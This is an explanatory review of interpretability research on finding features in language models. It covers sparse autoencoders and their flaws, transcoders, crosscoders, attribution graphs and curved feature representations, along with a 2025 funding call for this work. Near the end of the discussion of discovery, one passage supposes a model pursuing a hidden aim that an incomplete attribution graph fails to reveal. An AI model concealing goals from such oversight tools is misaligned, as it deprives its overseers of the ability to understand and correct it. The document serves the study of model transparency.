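# Finding feature representations in neural networks beyond sparse autoencoders

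## What the funder asked for and where sparse autoencoders fall short

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Training sets a network's internal numbers automatically, and nobody decides in advance what they represent, so researchers have to work that out afterwards. They look for the variables the network computes with, called features, and then trace how it combines them. A language model might have one feature for text in French and another for the first letter of a word. Single neurons are a poor guide to features because many of them respond to several unrelated things. The leading tool for finding features has instead been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to break the first network's internal state into simpler pieces.

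In 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder, sought better ways to find feature representations than sparse autoencoders. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) covered 21 areas of technical AI safety research, with roughly $40 million to spend over five months. The deadline was 15 April 2025, but the form stayed open until 15 July for revised and late entries. "Finding feature representations" was one of seven areas under model transparency. The funder starred the areas it was keenest on and put a dagger on those facing a high bar, and this one had neither mark. Later that year the funder changed its name to Coefficient Giving, as its *2025 Letter from the CEO* records.

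### The request

Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), the detailed guide to the 21 areas, credits SAEs and their descendants with "a significant breakthrough" and says that small improvements may still fix their faults. But many researchers were already working on those improvements. The funder wanted to pay for stress tests of the assumptions behind SAEs and for techniques that directly address their basic faults.

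Open Philanthropy suggested three directions, each of which drops an assumption behind sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The first is to look for nonlinear representations, meaning features that a network does not store along a straight line. For example, a researcher could train a small model in an environment simple enough that its features are known beforehand, then measure how linear they are. The second is to look for features that are not sparse. A sparse feature is inactive on most inputs, whereas one that tracks a word's position in the text is active on every word. The third is to decompose the network's weights, the fixed numbers that training produced, instead of the internal states that change with each input. For this direction, Open Philanthropy cited an argument by Chughtai and Bushnaq that studying one layer's states at a time may never reveal the true features, along with an early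 method by Braun and colleagues. Stochastic parameter decomposition, a later method of this kind, came after the request.

Open Philanthropy required only that applicants say which blind spot or limitation of sparse dictionaries they meant to tackle. It preferred substantial departures to small gains on established metrics, and wanted comparisons on SAEBench, a public set of tests for SAEs, where those tests suited the new method. It also warned about probes, which are classifiers trained to read some property from a network's internal state. A powerful probe can recover a property that the network never represented. One check is to retrain the probe on randomised labels, or on a suitably randomised network, and see whether it does nearly as well.

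It is hard to tell whether any of the money went to this area. TDAI (2025), a data analytics institute at Ohio State University, announced two grants under the call to the computer scientist Huan Sun, one on agents that operate computers and one on the limits of transformers, the architecture behind language models. Neither is described as a search for features. A June 2025 grant of $499,597 is closer in its methods, since Emma Pierson will use SAEs to find properties of prompts that lead models to harmful answers, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Study on Frontier Model Behavior* (2025). Good Ventures also lists $743,500 for interpretability research at Stanford under Christopher Potts. Neither Good Ventures description mentions the call. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts the funder's 2025 total for technical AI safety, security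 and fieldbuilding at $351 million but doesn't break it down by research area.

### Features, directions and superposition

For each token (a word or a piece of one), every layer of a language model produces a vector of numbers called an activation. In the strict sense, a feature is a variable that the network represents and uses, not just a property that can be detected in the activation. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by the feature's strength.

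If those directions all had to be at right angles, a layer with two dimensions could hold only two features. Superposition means storing more features than dimensions by letting their directions overlap. For example, a two-dimensional layer can store three features with directions 120 degrees apart: A at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.87) and C at (−0.5, −0.87). When only A is present, at strength 1, the activation is (1, 0). The reading for each feature is the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction, which gives 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C. The two −0.5 readings are interference, and a ReLU removes them by setting negative values to zero.

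The packing works only if features rarely occur together. When A and B are both present, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and the reading for each is 0.5 instead of 1. When all three are present, the directions cancel and the activation is (0, 0), the same as when no features are present. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of packing features this way to toy networks that Elhage and colleagues trained in 2022. Those networks learned to represent more features than they had dimensions when the features were sparse.

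### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is an attempt to undo this packing without labels. It has three stages.

1. The encoder multiplies the activation h by a learned matrix, adds a learned offset and sets negative results to zero. The output is a list z, far longer than h, whose entries are the latents. The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 had 33.5 million.
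2. The list z is the sparse code. For any one token nearly all of its entries should be zero.
3. The decoder holds one direction per latent. It scales each direction by its latent's value and adds them up, which gives a reconstruction ĥ.

Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The first term, the squared reconstruction error, keeps the reconstruction close to the original. Minimizing it alone could produce a code with thousands of latents active at once, which no one could interpret. The second term, the sparsity penalty, keeps the total of the latent values small, and would drive them all to zero if it were the only term. The constant λ sets the penalty's weight relative to the reconstruction error. Designers usually fix the decoder's directions at length 1, because otherwise training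 could lower the penalty by shrinking every latent and lengthening its direction to compensate. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest latents.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes an SAE's dictionary as one of "monosemantic, interpretable features", where monosemantic means having a single meaning. Researchers hope for these two properties, but the loss measures neither of them, nor does it measure how the network goes on to use the activation. A latent is whatever dictionary entry lowers the loss, and it may or may not match a feature.

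### Splitting and absorption

Open Philanthropy listed four problems with SAEs: complicated feature geometry, persistent reconstruction error, doubtful monosemanticity, and a failure to capture the most "atomic" variables. It raised feature splitting separately, under its direction on non-sparse features. It did not use the word "absorption", although it cited Chanin and colleagues, who described absorption in 2024.

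Feature splitting happens when a larger dictionary replaces one broad latent with several narrower ones. The narrower latents may be finer units of meaning, but splitting can also occur when there are no finer units to find. Cunningham and colleagues saw an apostrophe latent split into variants for different contexts and interpreted these as finer units. Makelov and colleagues later produced splitting in data drawn from two round clusters in 100 dimensions, where the correct number of features was two by construction. A randomly built dictionary of 1,000 latents still had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two, for penalty weights up to about 7. In GPT-2 small, an early language model, they also found a simple binary fact about word position spread over at least ten latents, each active on a small and apparently meaningless set of prompts.

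Absorption is the more insidious fault, and a small calculation shows its cause. Suppose the general feature "begins with S" points along (1, 0) and the specific feature "is the word *short*" points along (0, 1). The specific feature never occurs without the general one, so the network produces (1, 0) for other words that begin with S and (1, 1) for *short*.

The correct dictionary has one latent for each feature. To code (1, 1), it needs both latents at strength 1, for a total activation of 2. If a merged latent with direction (0.71, 0.71) replaces the specific one, it can code (1, 1) alone at strength 1.41, and the reconstruction is still perfect. For the general latent, the encoder only has to compute the first coordinate minus the second, which gives 1 on (1, 0) and 0 on (1, 1). Other words in S have a total activation of 1 under either dictionary. Each occurrence of *short* has a total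 activation 0.59 lower under the merged dictionary, so the sparsity penalty is lower for the wrong dictionary.

No other dictionary with directions of length 1 can achieve a lower penalty on (1, 1), because the latent sizes in any exact reconstruction add up to at least the length of that vector, which is 1.41. The penalty also falls smoothly as the directions merge, with a half-merged dictionary at about 1.62, so training can move from the true solution to the false one without the penalty ever rising. Penalizing the number of active latents instead of the sum of their sizes doesn't help either, because merging reduces that number from two to one.

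The remaining latent activates on words that begin with S, except *short*. The examples that activate it most strongly all begin with S, so a researcher who inspects them won't notice the exception. The two features in this example are orthogonal, with no superposition, so the problem comes from the training objective.

Shi and colleagues give a version of the derivation in which the decoder's directions may grow, so that the cost falls to 1. They caution that it covers only one family of very simple dictionaries and doesn't prove that the best solution for a real network absorbs anything. Chanin and colleagues did find a case of absorption in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. One latent tracked words beginning with S quite well (an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.81) but was inactive on *short*, where a different latent specific to that word was active instead. When they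 switched off the second latent, the model's score for the correct first letter fell by more than 6 relative to the wrong letters, while switching off any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. The effect vanished when they removed the "begins with S" direction from the second latent, which is good causal evidence of absorption, though only for one latent in one dictionary.

It is much less certain how common absorption is. Across many dictionaries, the average absorption rate reached about 0.35, rising with dictionary size and sparsity. But the measurement depends on three thresholds that the researchers set by hand, and it covers little besides first-letter spelling.

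Smaller dictionaries cause a different distortion. In later work, Chanin and colleagues found that an SAE with too few latents merges features that tend to occur together, which they call hedging. Hedging comes from the reconstruction term and worsens as the dictionary shrinks, so an engineer who picks a size to avoid one distortion makes the other worse.

### Error that larger dictionaries do not remove

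Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations better, but the error may not shrink to zero. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted the share of variance left unexplained with the formula 0.186 + 2.708 × n^(−0.317), where n is the number of latents. On that curve, 16,000 latents leave about 31% unexplained and a million leave about 22%, and the unexplained share never falls below 18.6%, however many latents are added. As Shi and colleagues point out, this floor is an extrapolation beyond any dictionary Engels and colleagues measured. It also doesn't show what another method could achieve. Gao and colleagues also needed a constant term to fit their results, and did not determine its origin.

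The missing part has structure. Engels and colleagues could predict the size of the error from the activation, accounting for 70% to 95% of its variation, and small and large dictionaries reconstructed largely the same tokens badly. The network also uses the missing part. Marks and colleagues built circuits, partial diagrams of a model's computation, out of SAE latents plus the leftover error. Deleting the error from the main channel between layers severely disrupted these circuits. An explanation that uses only latents can therefore omit something the behaviour depends on.

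### Mixed meanings and the search for atoms

Even the latents an SAE finds are hard to evaluate. In Anthropic's procedure, a second language model writes a description of each latent and uses it to predict when the latent will be active. The latent's interpretability score is the correlation between these predictions and its real activity. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), a critique of this work, objects that Anthropic presents many latents as matching human concepts while conceding that others are not interpretable. Anyone who wants to use the dictionary therefore needs a way to tell which latents are interpretable.

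Descriptions are also easy to find, even for random directions. In 2021 Bolukbasi and colleagues showed people the sentences that most strongly activated single coordinates of BERT, an older language model, and those that most strongly activated random directions. The annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for coordinates and 82% of the sets for random directions, compared with 14% of the sets of sentences picked at random. A convincing label is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the labeled direction.

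Testing the complaint about "atomic" features requires a definition of "atomic". Leask and colleagues proposed one in 2025, calling a latent atomic if it does not break down into a few simpler latents. To test this, they took the 49,152 decoder directions of an SAE for GPT-2 and trained a second SAE on them with only 2,304 latents. The second SAE explained about 55% of the variance in those directions, using about four latents for each. Many of the original latents therefore seem to be combinations of simpler ones. This is consistent with absorption, where one latent for a combination incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than a separate latent for each part.

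However, that test only takes apart the SAE's directions and doesn't intervene on the network, so it can't show that the network treats the parts separately. A stricter criterion would be causal. If a latent is a compound, changing one part should affect the model's behaviour differently from changing another. If several narrow latents are one feature, swapping them for each other should not change the model's behaviour. Shi and colleagues found no study establishing whether the pieces of the word-position latents in GPT-2 small play distinct roles.

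## The case for extending sparse dictionaries

Researchers who want to keep sparse dictionaries acknowledge most of these faults. They argue that dictionaries already produce readable units in a commercial model, and that much of the trouble comes from a training target that doesn't account for how the network uses an activation. They think a better target could fix the worst faults without changing the rest of the method.

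In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) sorts the complaints into two groups. Some dictionaries describe a real mechanism but use many latents where a simpler description exists, which Olah thinks makes the network harder to understand. Others produce the right output through a different mechanism from the network's own, so their outputs may differ from the network's on unfamiliar inputs. He calls this second problem a failure of mechanistic faithfulness and worries about it more, though he thinks better training may fix it.

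### Changing what the dictionary predicts

In a transformer layer, attention moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately through a bank of neurons. If one SAE sits before an MLP and another after it, the effect of an early latent on a later one passes through all those neurons and depends on the input. A transcoder avoids this by predicting the MLP's output from its input, so the transcoder's latents replace the neurons. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used this to study input-independent connections between latents.

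| Method | Reads | Must predict |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | An activation | The same activation |
| Transcoder | An MLP's input | That MLP's output |
| Crosscoder | Usually activations from several layers or models | All of those activations |
| Cross-layer transcoder | The activation at one layer | The MLP outputs at that layer and every later one |

*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports that transcoders with an added linear path from input to output gave a better trade-off than SAEs between keeping latents readable and preserving the model's predictions. Shi and colleagues note that published comparisons of fidelity alone give conflicting rankings of transcoders and SAEs trained at the same site.

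If each layer has its own dictionary, a feature that persists through ten layers appears in ten of them. A crosscoder can instead represent it with one latent that has a different direction for each layer. The cross-layer transcoder combines this idea with that of the transcoder. Each of its latents reads from one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic.

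A cross-layer transcoder can make an explanation much shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen latents activating other Copenhagen latents. The cross-layer transcoder replaced this chain with latents in the first layer.

### Latents that only look new

A crosscoder can also compare two models, such as a base model and the chat model trained from it. The models share one sparse code, but each latent has a separate direction for each model. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed that a latent whose base direction has length zero often represents a concept the base model already had, so the zero length isn't reliable evidence that chat training created the concept. This happens for two reasons.

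The first is shrinkage. The usual penalty on a latent is its activation times the summed lengths of its two directions, one for each model. Suppose a feature has strength 3 in the chat model and 0.9 in the base model, the penalty weight is 2, and the latent's activation is 1. Training then minimises (strength − d)² + 2d for each model, where d is the direction's length. The minimum is at the strength minus 1, or at zero if that would be negative, so the chat direction gets length 2 and the base direction gets length 0. The latent looks new to the chat model, although the base model already had the feature at 30% of its chat-model strength.

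The second reason is that the penalty is the same for one shared latent as for two separate ones. A latent with a direction of length 1 in each model adds 2 to the penalty, and so does a pair of latents that each have a direction of length 1 in only one model. The crosscoder can therefore split a shared concept into a "chat-only" latent and a "base-only" latent. Minder and colleagues found such pairs pointing in exactly the same direction.

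To catch both errors, they rescaled each suspect latent to best fit the base model's activations, did the same for the chat model, and divided the first scale by the second. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. In the example above, the ratio would be 0.3. In Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 "chat-only" latents from the standard crosscoder failed the test.

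The fix was to replace the length penalty with BatchTopK, a rule that keeps only a fixed number of the largest latents in each batch. A pair of twins now takes up two of these places, while a shared latent takes up one. After this change, most of the chat-only latents passed, including interpretable ones for false statements by the user and for several kinds of refusal. To test the latents' causal effect, Minder and colleagues ranked them by how chat-specific they appeared from their direction lengths, then added them to the base model's activations. Over the opening tokens of a response, the top half closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions and the bottom half closed 6%.

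This is probably the best example in support of the extenders' argument, because a specific fault was traced to a specific term in the loss and disappeared when that term was removed. But over full responses, the part of the chat activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct still carried at least as much of the behavioural difference as the part it captured. The method also cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one that has started to activate in new places.

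### How to build an attribution graph

Cross-layer transcoders matter most for tracing how a model reached a particular output. The procedure of Ameisen and colleagues has five steps.

1. Replace every MLP with the transcoder's latents. This gives a replacement model.
2. For one prompt, add back the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction, as an "error node". Hold the attention patterns, and the divisors that normalise activations, at their values in the original model. The result matches the original exactly, but, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out, only on that prompt.
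3. Draw an edge from each active latent to each later one. Its weight is the source's activation times the linear effect of one unit of the source on the target. If the source has activation 3 and each unit adds 0.5 to the target's input, the edge is 1.5. The incoming edges add up to the target's total input before its threshold.
4. Prune. The default settings remove about nine nodes in ten and lose about 20% of the explained behaviour. Researchers then group similar latents by hand.
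5. Suppress or boost a group of latents in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using a dictionary of 30 million latents. For example, the model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, Dallas latents activate Texas latents, the word "capital" activates latents for saying a capital, and both paths lead to latents for saying "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut alongside these steps.

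The intervention makes the example convincing. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas latents and switched on California latents taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not have produced that answer, so the model must have been using something like an intermediate "which state" variable.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method works on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are the successes. Without error nodes, the replacement model picked the same next token as the original model 50% of the time. That figure is for the 18-layer model, measured on prompts where the original predicted the correct token with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easy cases.

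Others have since reproduced the basic results. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library, reaches a replacement score of about 0.8 on GPT-2 and a small Llama model. This score is roughly the share of influence on the output that traces back through latents to the prompt rather than to error nodes. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode also worked together on Neuronpedia, a public interpretability platform, to replicate and extend the graphs.

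### Whether the graph describes the original model

The error nodes guarantee that the graph's output matches the model's, so the match is not evidence that the two share a mechanism. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares the replacement model to a model organism in biology, because the explanation directly explains the substitute and applies to the original model only if the substitute is faithful to it.

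Interventions are the main test of that. Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence between pairs of latents in their graphs with the real effect of switching off the earlier latent, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. They also made the same change in both models and compared the responses. One layer later the responses were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies compounded from layer to layer. The discrepancies were slightly worse for larger dictionaries, which is evidence against the expectation that scale will solve the problem.

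The graphs also leave out how attention patterns form. Given a story about "Aunt Sally" that breaks off after a later "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it came after "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts of this kind.

Olah's toy model shows how a transcoder can go wrong even when attention isn't involved. The original layer computes the absolute value of each coordinate separately, and a transcoder trained on random inputs recovers that mechanism almost exactly. Olah then made 5% of the training inputs identical, with 1 in the first three coordinates and 0 elsewhere. Although the original layer had memorised nothing, the transcoder developed a latent that detected this input and produced the whole output, because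 the sparsity penalty is lower for one active latent than for three.

Olah proposes matching the layer's Jacobian, which is the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the original layer, each output depends only on its own input, but the memorising latent makes each of three outputs depend on all three inputs. When Olah added a penalty for the mismatch between the two Jacobians, the memorising latent disappeared. This result comes from a toy model, and he suspects that a network with superposition would need only approximate matching, since overlapping features blur its Jacobian.

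Cross-layer transcoders can also skip steps in the computation they are meant to represent. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, describes a toy network that computes a Boolean function in two steps. The transcoder reproduced the network's outputs in one step, directly from the inputs.

The sparsity penalty encourages this. The penalty on an active latent depends on the length of all its output directions joined end to end as a single vector. Adding a second direction of length 1 raises that length from 1 to 1.41, an increase of 0.41, whereas a new latent at the later layer would add 1. The penalty that collapsed seven Copenhagen steps into one can therefore also erase a step that the network really takes. Ameisen and colleagues had noticed this danger in the same example, where an exchange between Copenhagen and Denmark latents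 vanished from the cross-layer graph. The evidence of skipped steps in real models is still preliminary, but it matters because the graphs are mainly used to find out whether a model took an intermediate step at all.

### Tests with known features and random dictionaries

The argument so far depends on the latents themselves being worth connecting. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this for ordinary SAEs with synthetic features in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, built each activation from about 20 of them, and gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and sparsity.

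When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, almost all from among the most common. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents for each input, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK came close to only three of the 3,200. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't imply that a dictionary has found the right features. But TopK's success shows that the problem was solvable and that the training rule made the difference, which is roughly what proponents of extending sparse dictionaries have argued.

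The second experiment used real activations from Gemma-2-2B, whose true features are unknown. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with one part held at or near random values and compared them with normal ones.

| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability of latents | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a concept from one latent | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

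The closest matches come from the mildest restriction, which required each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Training can still give such a direction a component of length up to 0.6 perpendicular to that starting point, which is a lot of freedom across 73,728 latents. With completely frozen directions, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, and explained variance was 0.58, compared with 0.85 for a trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues describe their result as a criticism of the evaluations rather than a verdict on SAEs, and they did not test transcoders or crosscoders.

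The interpretability score is especially suspect because a description can fit a latent's examples and still be wrong about its role. When Ameisen and colleagues checked latents against all 10,000 two-digit addition problems, they found that they had mislabelled some. One latent they had labelled "the sum ends in 5" actually responded to a 6 and a 9 in the inputs.

SAEBench, the test suite on which Open Philanthropy wanted comparisons, also has flaws. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of its measures. Two of them, which test whether removing latents removes a chosen concept, could give worse scores the longer an SAE trained, and Chanin recommends abandoning both. The most reliable measure uses 113 concept-detection datasets, up from five in the original version, but even with this measure it is hard to distinguish variants of the same design.

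Chanin's audit estimates that two single runs of the original one-latent detection test must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be meaningful. He measured this on a different SAE, but if that figure carries over, the gap of 0.03 between partly random and trained dictionaries in the table above is within the noise, and the test can't show whether the trained SAE is better.

### Instability between training runs

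Two SAEs trained on the same activations often find different latents, which is evidence against treating latents as the network's own features. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) cites work by Paulo and Belrose showing that sparse codes can change from run to run, although other researchers have found the dictionaries of TopK SAEs fairly stable.

A stable dictionary doesn't guarantee a unique code for each activation, as Nelson and colleagues prove. For example, a dictionary might contain four directions in a plane, at 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees. The activation (1, 1) is the sum of the first and last at strength 1 each, or of the middle two at about 0.73 each. Both codes are exact and use two latents, so a researcher could read two different sets of concepts from the same activation.

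Among other remedies, Nelson and colleagues let latents take negative values, so that a concept and its opposite can share an entry, and encourage latents that are active together to point in clearly different directions. The resulting SAEs were more stable than TopK ones and had lower reconstruction error. But agreement between runs is only a precondition for finding the true features, as they acknowledge, because every run could make the same mistake.

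Some mistakes seem to be built into the training objective. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, Dorrell (2026) derived feature splitting and absorption from the reconstruction and sparsity terms alone, whatever the encoder. In the limit of a very wide dictionary, every distinct direction in the data gets its own latent. Cross-layer transcoders show the same tendency. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent active on all of them, and the latents became less general as the dictionary grew. Those who want to extend sparse dictionaries are right to blame the objective, but a transcoder keeps the sparsity term, so it still has this part of the problem.

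### Discovery without true features

Poor results on practical tasks reduced enthusiasm for SAEs more than any other setback. Kantamneni and colleagues compared classifiers trained on SAE latents with simple probes trained directly on the activations of Gemma-2-9B, across 113 tasks such as recognising the names of basketball players. The SAE classifiers had no advantage, even when data was scarce or labels were noisy. Wu and colleagues found that plain prompting beat SAEs both at detecting a concept and at steering a model towards one. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in 2025 that it would give SAE research lower priority.

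Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reply that these tasks all start from a concept that the researcher has already chosen. A probe should win there, because an SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the activation it came from. A probe cannot suggest a concept that nobody thought to look for, and an SAE supplies a long list of candidates. In one study that they cite, researchers used SAE latents to find which properties of news headlines predict reader engagement. The latents led to more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or prompting did. (One of the paper's authors is Emma Pierson, whose grant to search for harmful properties of prompts is work of this kind.)

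On this view, a dictionary can be useful even if it doesn't contain the network's true features. Once researchers have found a candidate concept by looking at a latent, they can label the texts for that concept directly and test the hypothesis without the SAE, so an unreliable latent wastes time but doesn't corrupt the result. Lindsey and colleagues make a similar argument when they compare their method to a microscope, whose value depends on the discoveries it makes possible.

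The reply works for headlines, where the check is independent of the dictionary, and for the Sacramento experiment, where the evidence was the original model's changed answer. It is much weaker when a graph is used to rule out a mechanism, for instance to show that a model is not pursuing some hidden aim. A missing latent, an error node or a skipped step could each keep the mechanism from showing up in the graph, and later checks on the concepts found with the dictionary will not reveal one that it missed.

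## The case that many features are not single sparse directions

Extensions of sparse dictionaries still assume that a feature is a single direction that is inactive on most inputs. Some researchers think this assumption is the main problem. If a network stores the day of the week in two dimensions, or tracks position in the text on every token, a dictionary of sparse directions will describe those features badly, however well it is trained.

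Critics often run three claims together:

1. A feature may need several dimensions, such as a plane instead of a line.
2. It may be curved within those dimensions. For example, the days of the week may occupy only a circle in their plane. Researchers call such a shape a manifold.
3. It may not be linearly readable at all, meaning that no weighted sum of the activation's entries, compared with a cutoff, recovers it.

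Only the third claim conflicts with a broad reading of the linear representation hypothesis, in which an activation is a sum of features that each have their own flat subspace. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) uses this reading. A circle in a plane fits it, because each of a point's two coordinates is the dot product of the activation with a fixed direction. The circle contradicts only the narrower version that SAEs rely on, in which each feature has one direction.

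### Evidence for curved features

Engels and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for more shapes in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They wrote prompts that differed mainly in one quantity, such as a person's age, and plotted the activations along the few axes of greatest variation. Days formed a circle, years a helix, and colours a bowl-shaped surface with hue running around it. Age and temperature formed bent lines.

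A shape in a plot could merely reflect the statistics of the training text, so Bhalla and colleagues also shifted an activation in small steps from the average for one value to the average for the next. As the activation moved along the temperature line, the probabilities of words such as "freezing", "warm" and "burning" changed smoothly. This shows that position on the shape affects the output, but it doesn't show that the network uses the whole shape as one feature.

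In one case, the network also appears to compute with the curve. According to *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues found that a model tracks the number of characters so far on a curve when deciding where to break a line. Attention heads then twist this curve to compare the count with the line width. The sky-sphere paper itself reports that Mistral Large 2 represents the positions of stars on a sphere.

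### Seven latents for seven days

If the seven days of the week are equally spaced around a unit circle, they are 51.4 degrees apart, with Monday at (1, 0) and Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78). A dictionary could describe these points with the plane's two axes. Latent activations cannot be negative, so this takes four latents, one for each end of each axis. Tuesday then has a total activation of 0.62 + 0.78 = 1.40, and the average over the week is 1.27.

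Alternatively, the dictionary could have one latent per day, each pointing in that day's direction. The reconstruction is still perfect, and the total activation is now 1 for every day, so the sparsity penalty favours seven latents over four. But the code no longer represents the order of the days, because Monday's code differs from Tuesday's as much as it differs from Thursday's. Only the angles between the latents' directions still reflect the order, and inspecting the latents one at a time doesn't reveal those angles.

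Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) proved a general version of this in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*. When a feature is spread evenly over a circle or sphere and a set of axes already reconstructs its whole subspace, adding a new direction still lowers the penalised loss. The proof covers autoencoders that penalise total activation, but not designs such as TopK.

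They also proved a result about how many latents a feature needs when fewer may be active at once than it has dimensions. If only one latent may be active and the feature fills a three-dimensional sphere, the minimum number of latents grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error roughly quadruples the number. Three axes are enough to reconstruct the feature perfectly when three latents may be active.

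### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways an SAE can represent a shape. They call two of these "tiling", because many latents each cover part of the shape.

| Outcome | Latents active along the shape | Relation between those latents |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | The same small group everywhere | Active together |
| Shattering | Different latents in different places | Rarely active together |
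| Dilution | Overlapping sets, with no small group sufficient | Mixed |

To see when each occurs, they built 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips, in a 128-dimensional space. They made each artificial activation by adding together one point from each of four shapes. They then trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents and varied the number of latents active per input from 3 to 25. The SAEs captured the shapes best with around four active latents. With fewer, the shapes shattered, and with many more they were diluted.

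The SAEs trained on Llama 3.1 8B mostly showed dilution. In all five designs tested, reconstructing a shape well took many more latents than the shape had dimensions. On the helix of years, some latents responded to the final digit, becoming active once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

The shape can sometimes be recovered afterwards by looking at which latents are active together. Bhalla and colleagues fitted an Ising model, which estimates how much activity in one latent raises or lowers the chance of activity in another, given the rest. Grouping strongly linked latents, whether the link was positive or negative, recovered the artificial shapes. In Llama it recovered temperature, colour and political bias, along with an unexpected shape for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. Grouping latents by the similarity of their directions failed,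 although that comparison used only three shapes with three latents each. Bhalla and colleagues regard the Ising method as a workaround, because latents with mixed roles blur the groups.

### Whether common shapes crowd out rare features

Tiling would be more harmful if it used latents that could have represented something else. Michaud and colleagues treat SAE training as dividing a fixed number of latents among features. One latent is enough for a simple on-off feature, and a second adds nothing. With a curved feature, each extra latent may keep improving the reconstruction slightly. If that feature is very common, these small improvements can outweigh the benefit of representing a rare feature at all.

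Suppose the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on a feature with n latents falls as n^−β. If β is smaller than α, the number of features that a dictionary of N latents finds grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times larger finds about five times as many features. In one simulation where only the most common feature was curved, a dictionary of 100 million latents found 3 million features.

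These values are plausible but uncertain. Michaud and colleagues estimated α at 0.5 to 0.7 from how often latents are active in SAEs for Gemma models, and measured β at about 0.05 on hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions. When they also let the feature's strength vary, so that the points filled a thick shell, the SAEs stopped benefiting from more latents after about two per dimension. Real features do vary in strength, and they call this probably the strongest argument against their worry. The dilution in Llama shows that SAEs use redundant latents, but not that they miss rarer features as a result.

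### A geometric account of unstable latents

Bhalla and colleagues think curved features explain why repeated SAE training runs find different latents. A circle can be divided into arcs in many equally good ways, so two SAEs could describe the same feature without sharing any latents. When they compared SAEs of different designs, the codes for points along a known shape matched well even though the latents' directions matched poorly.

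*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in autoencoders whose latents respond to squared readings of the activation. Individual latents agreed by only 15 to 50% between versions trained with different sparsity penalties, but the overall subspace they covered agreed by more than 90% when the penalties were similar.

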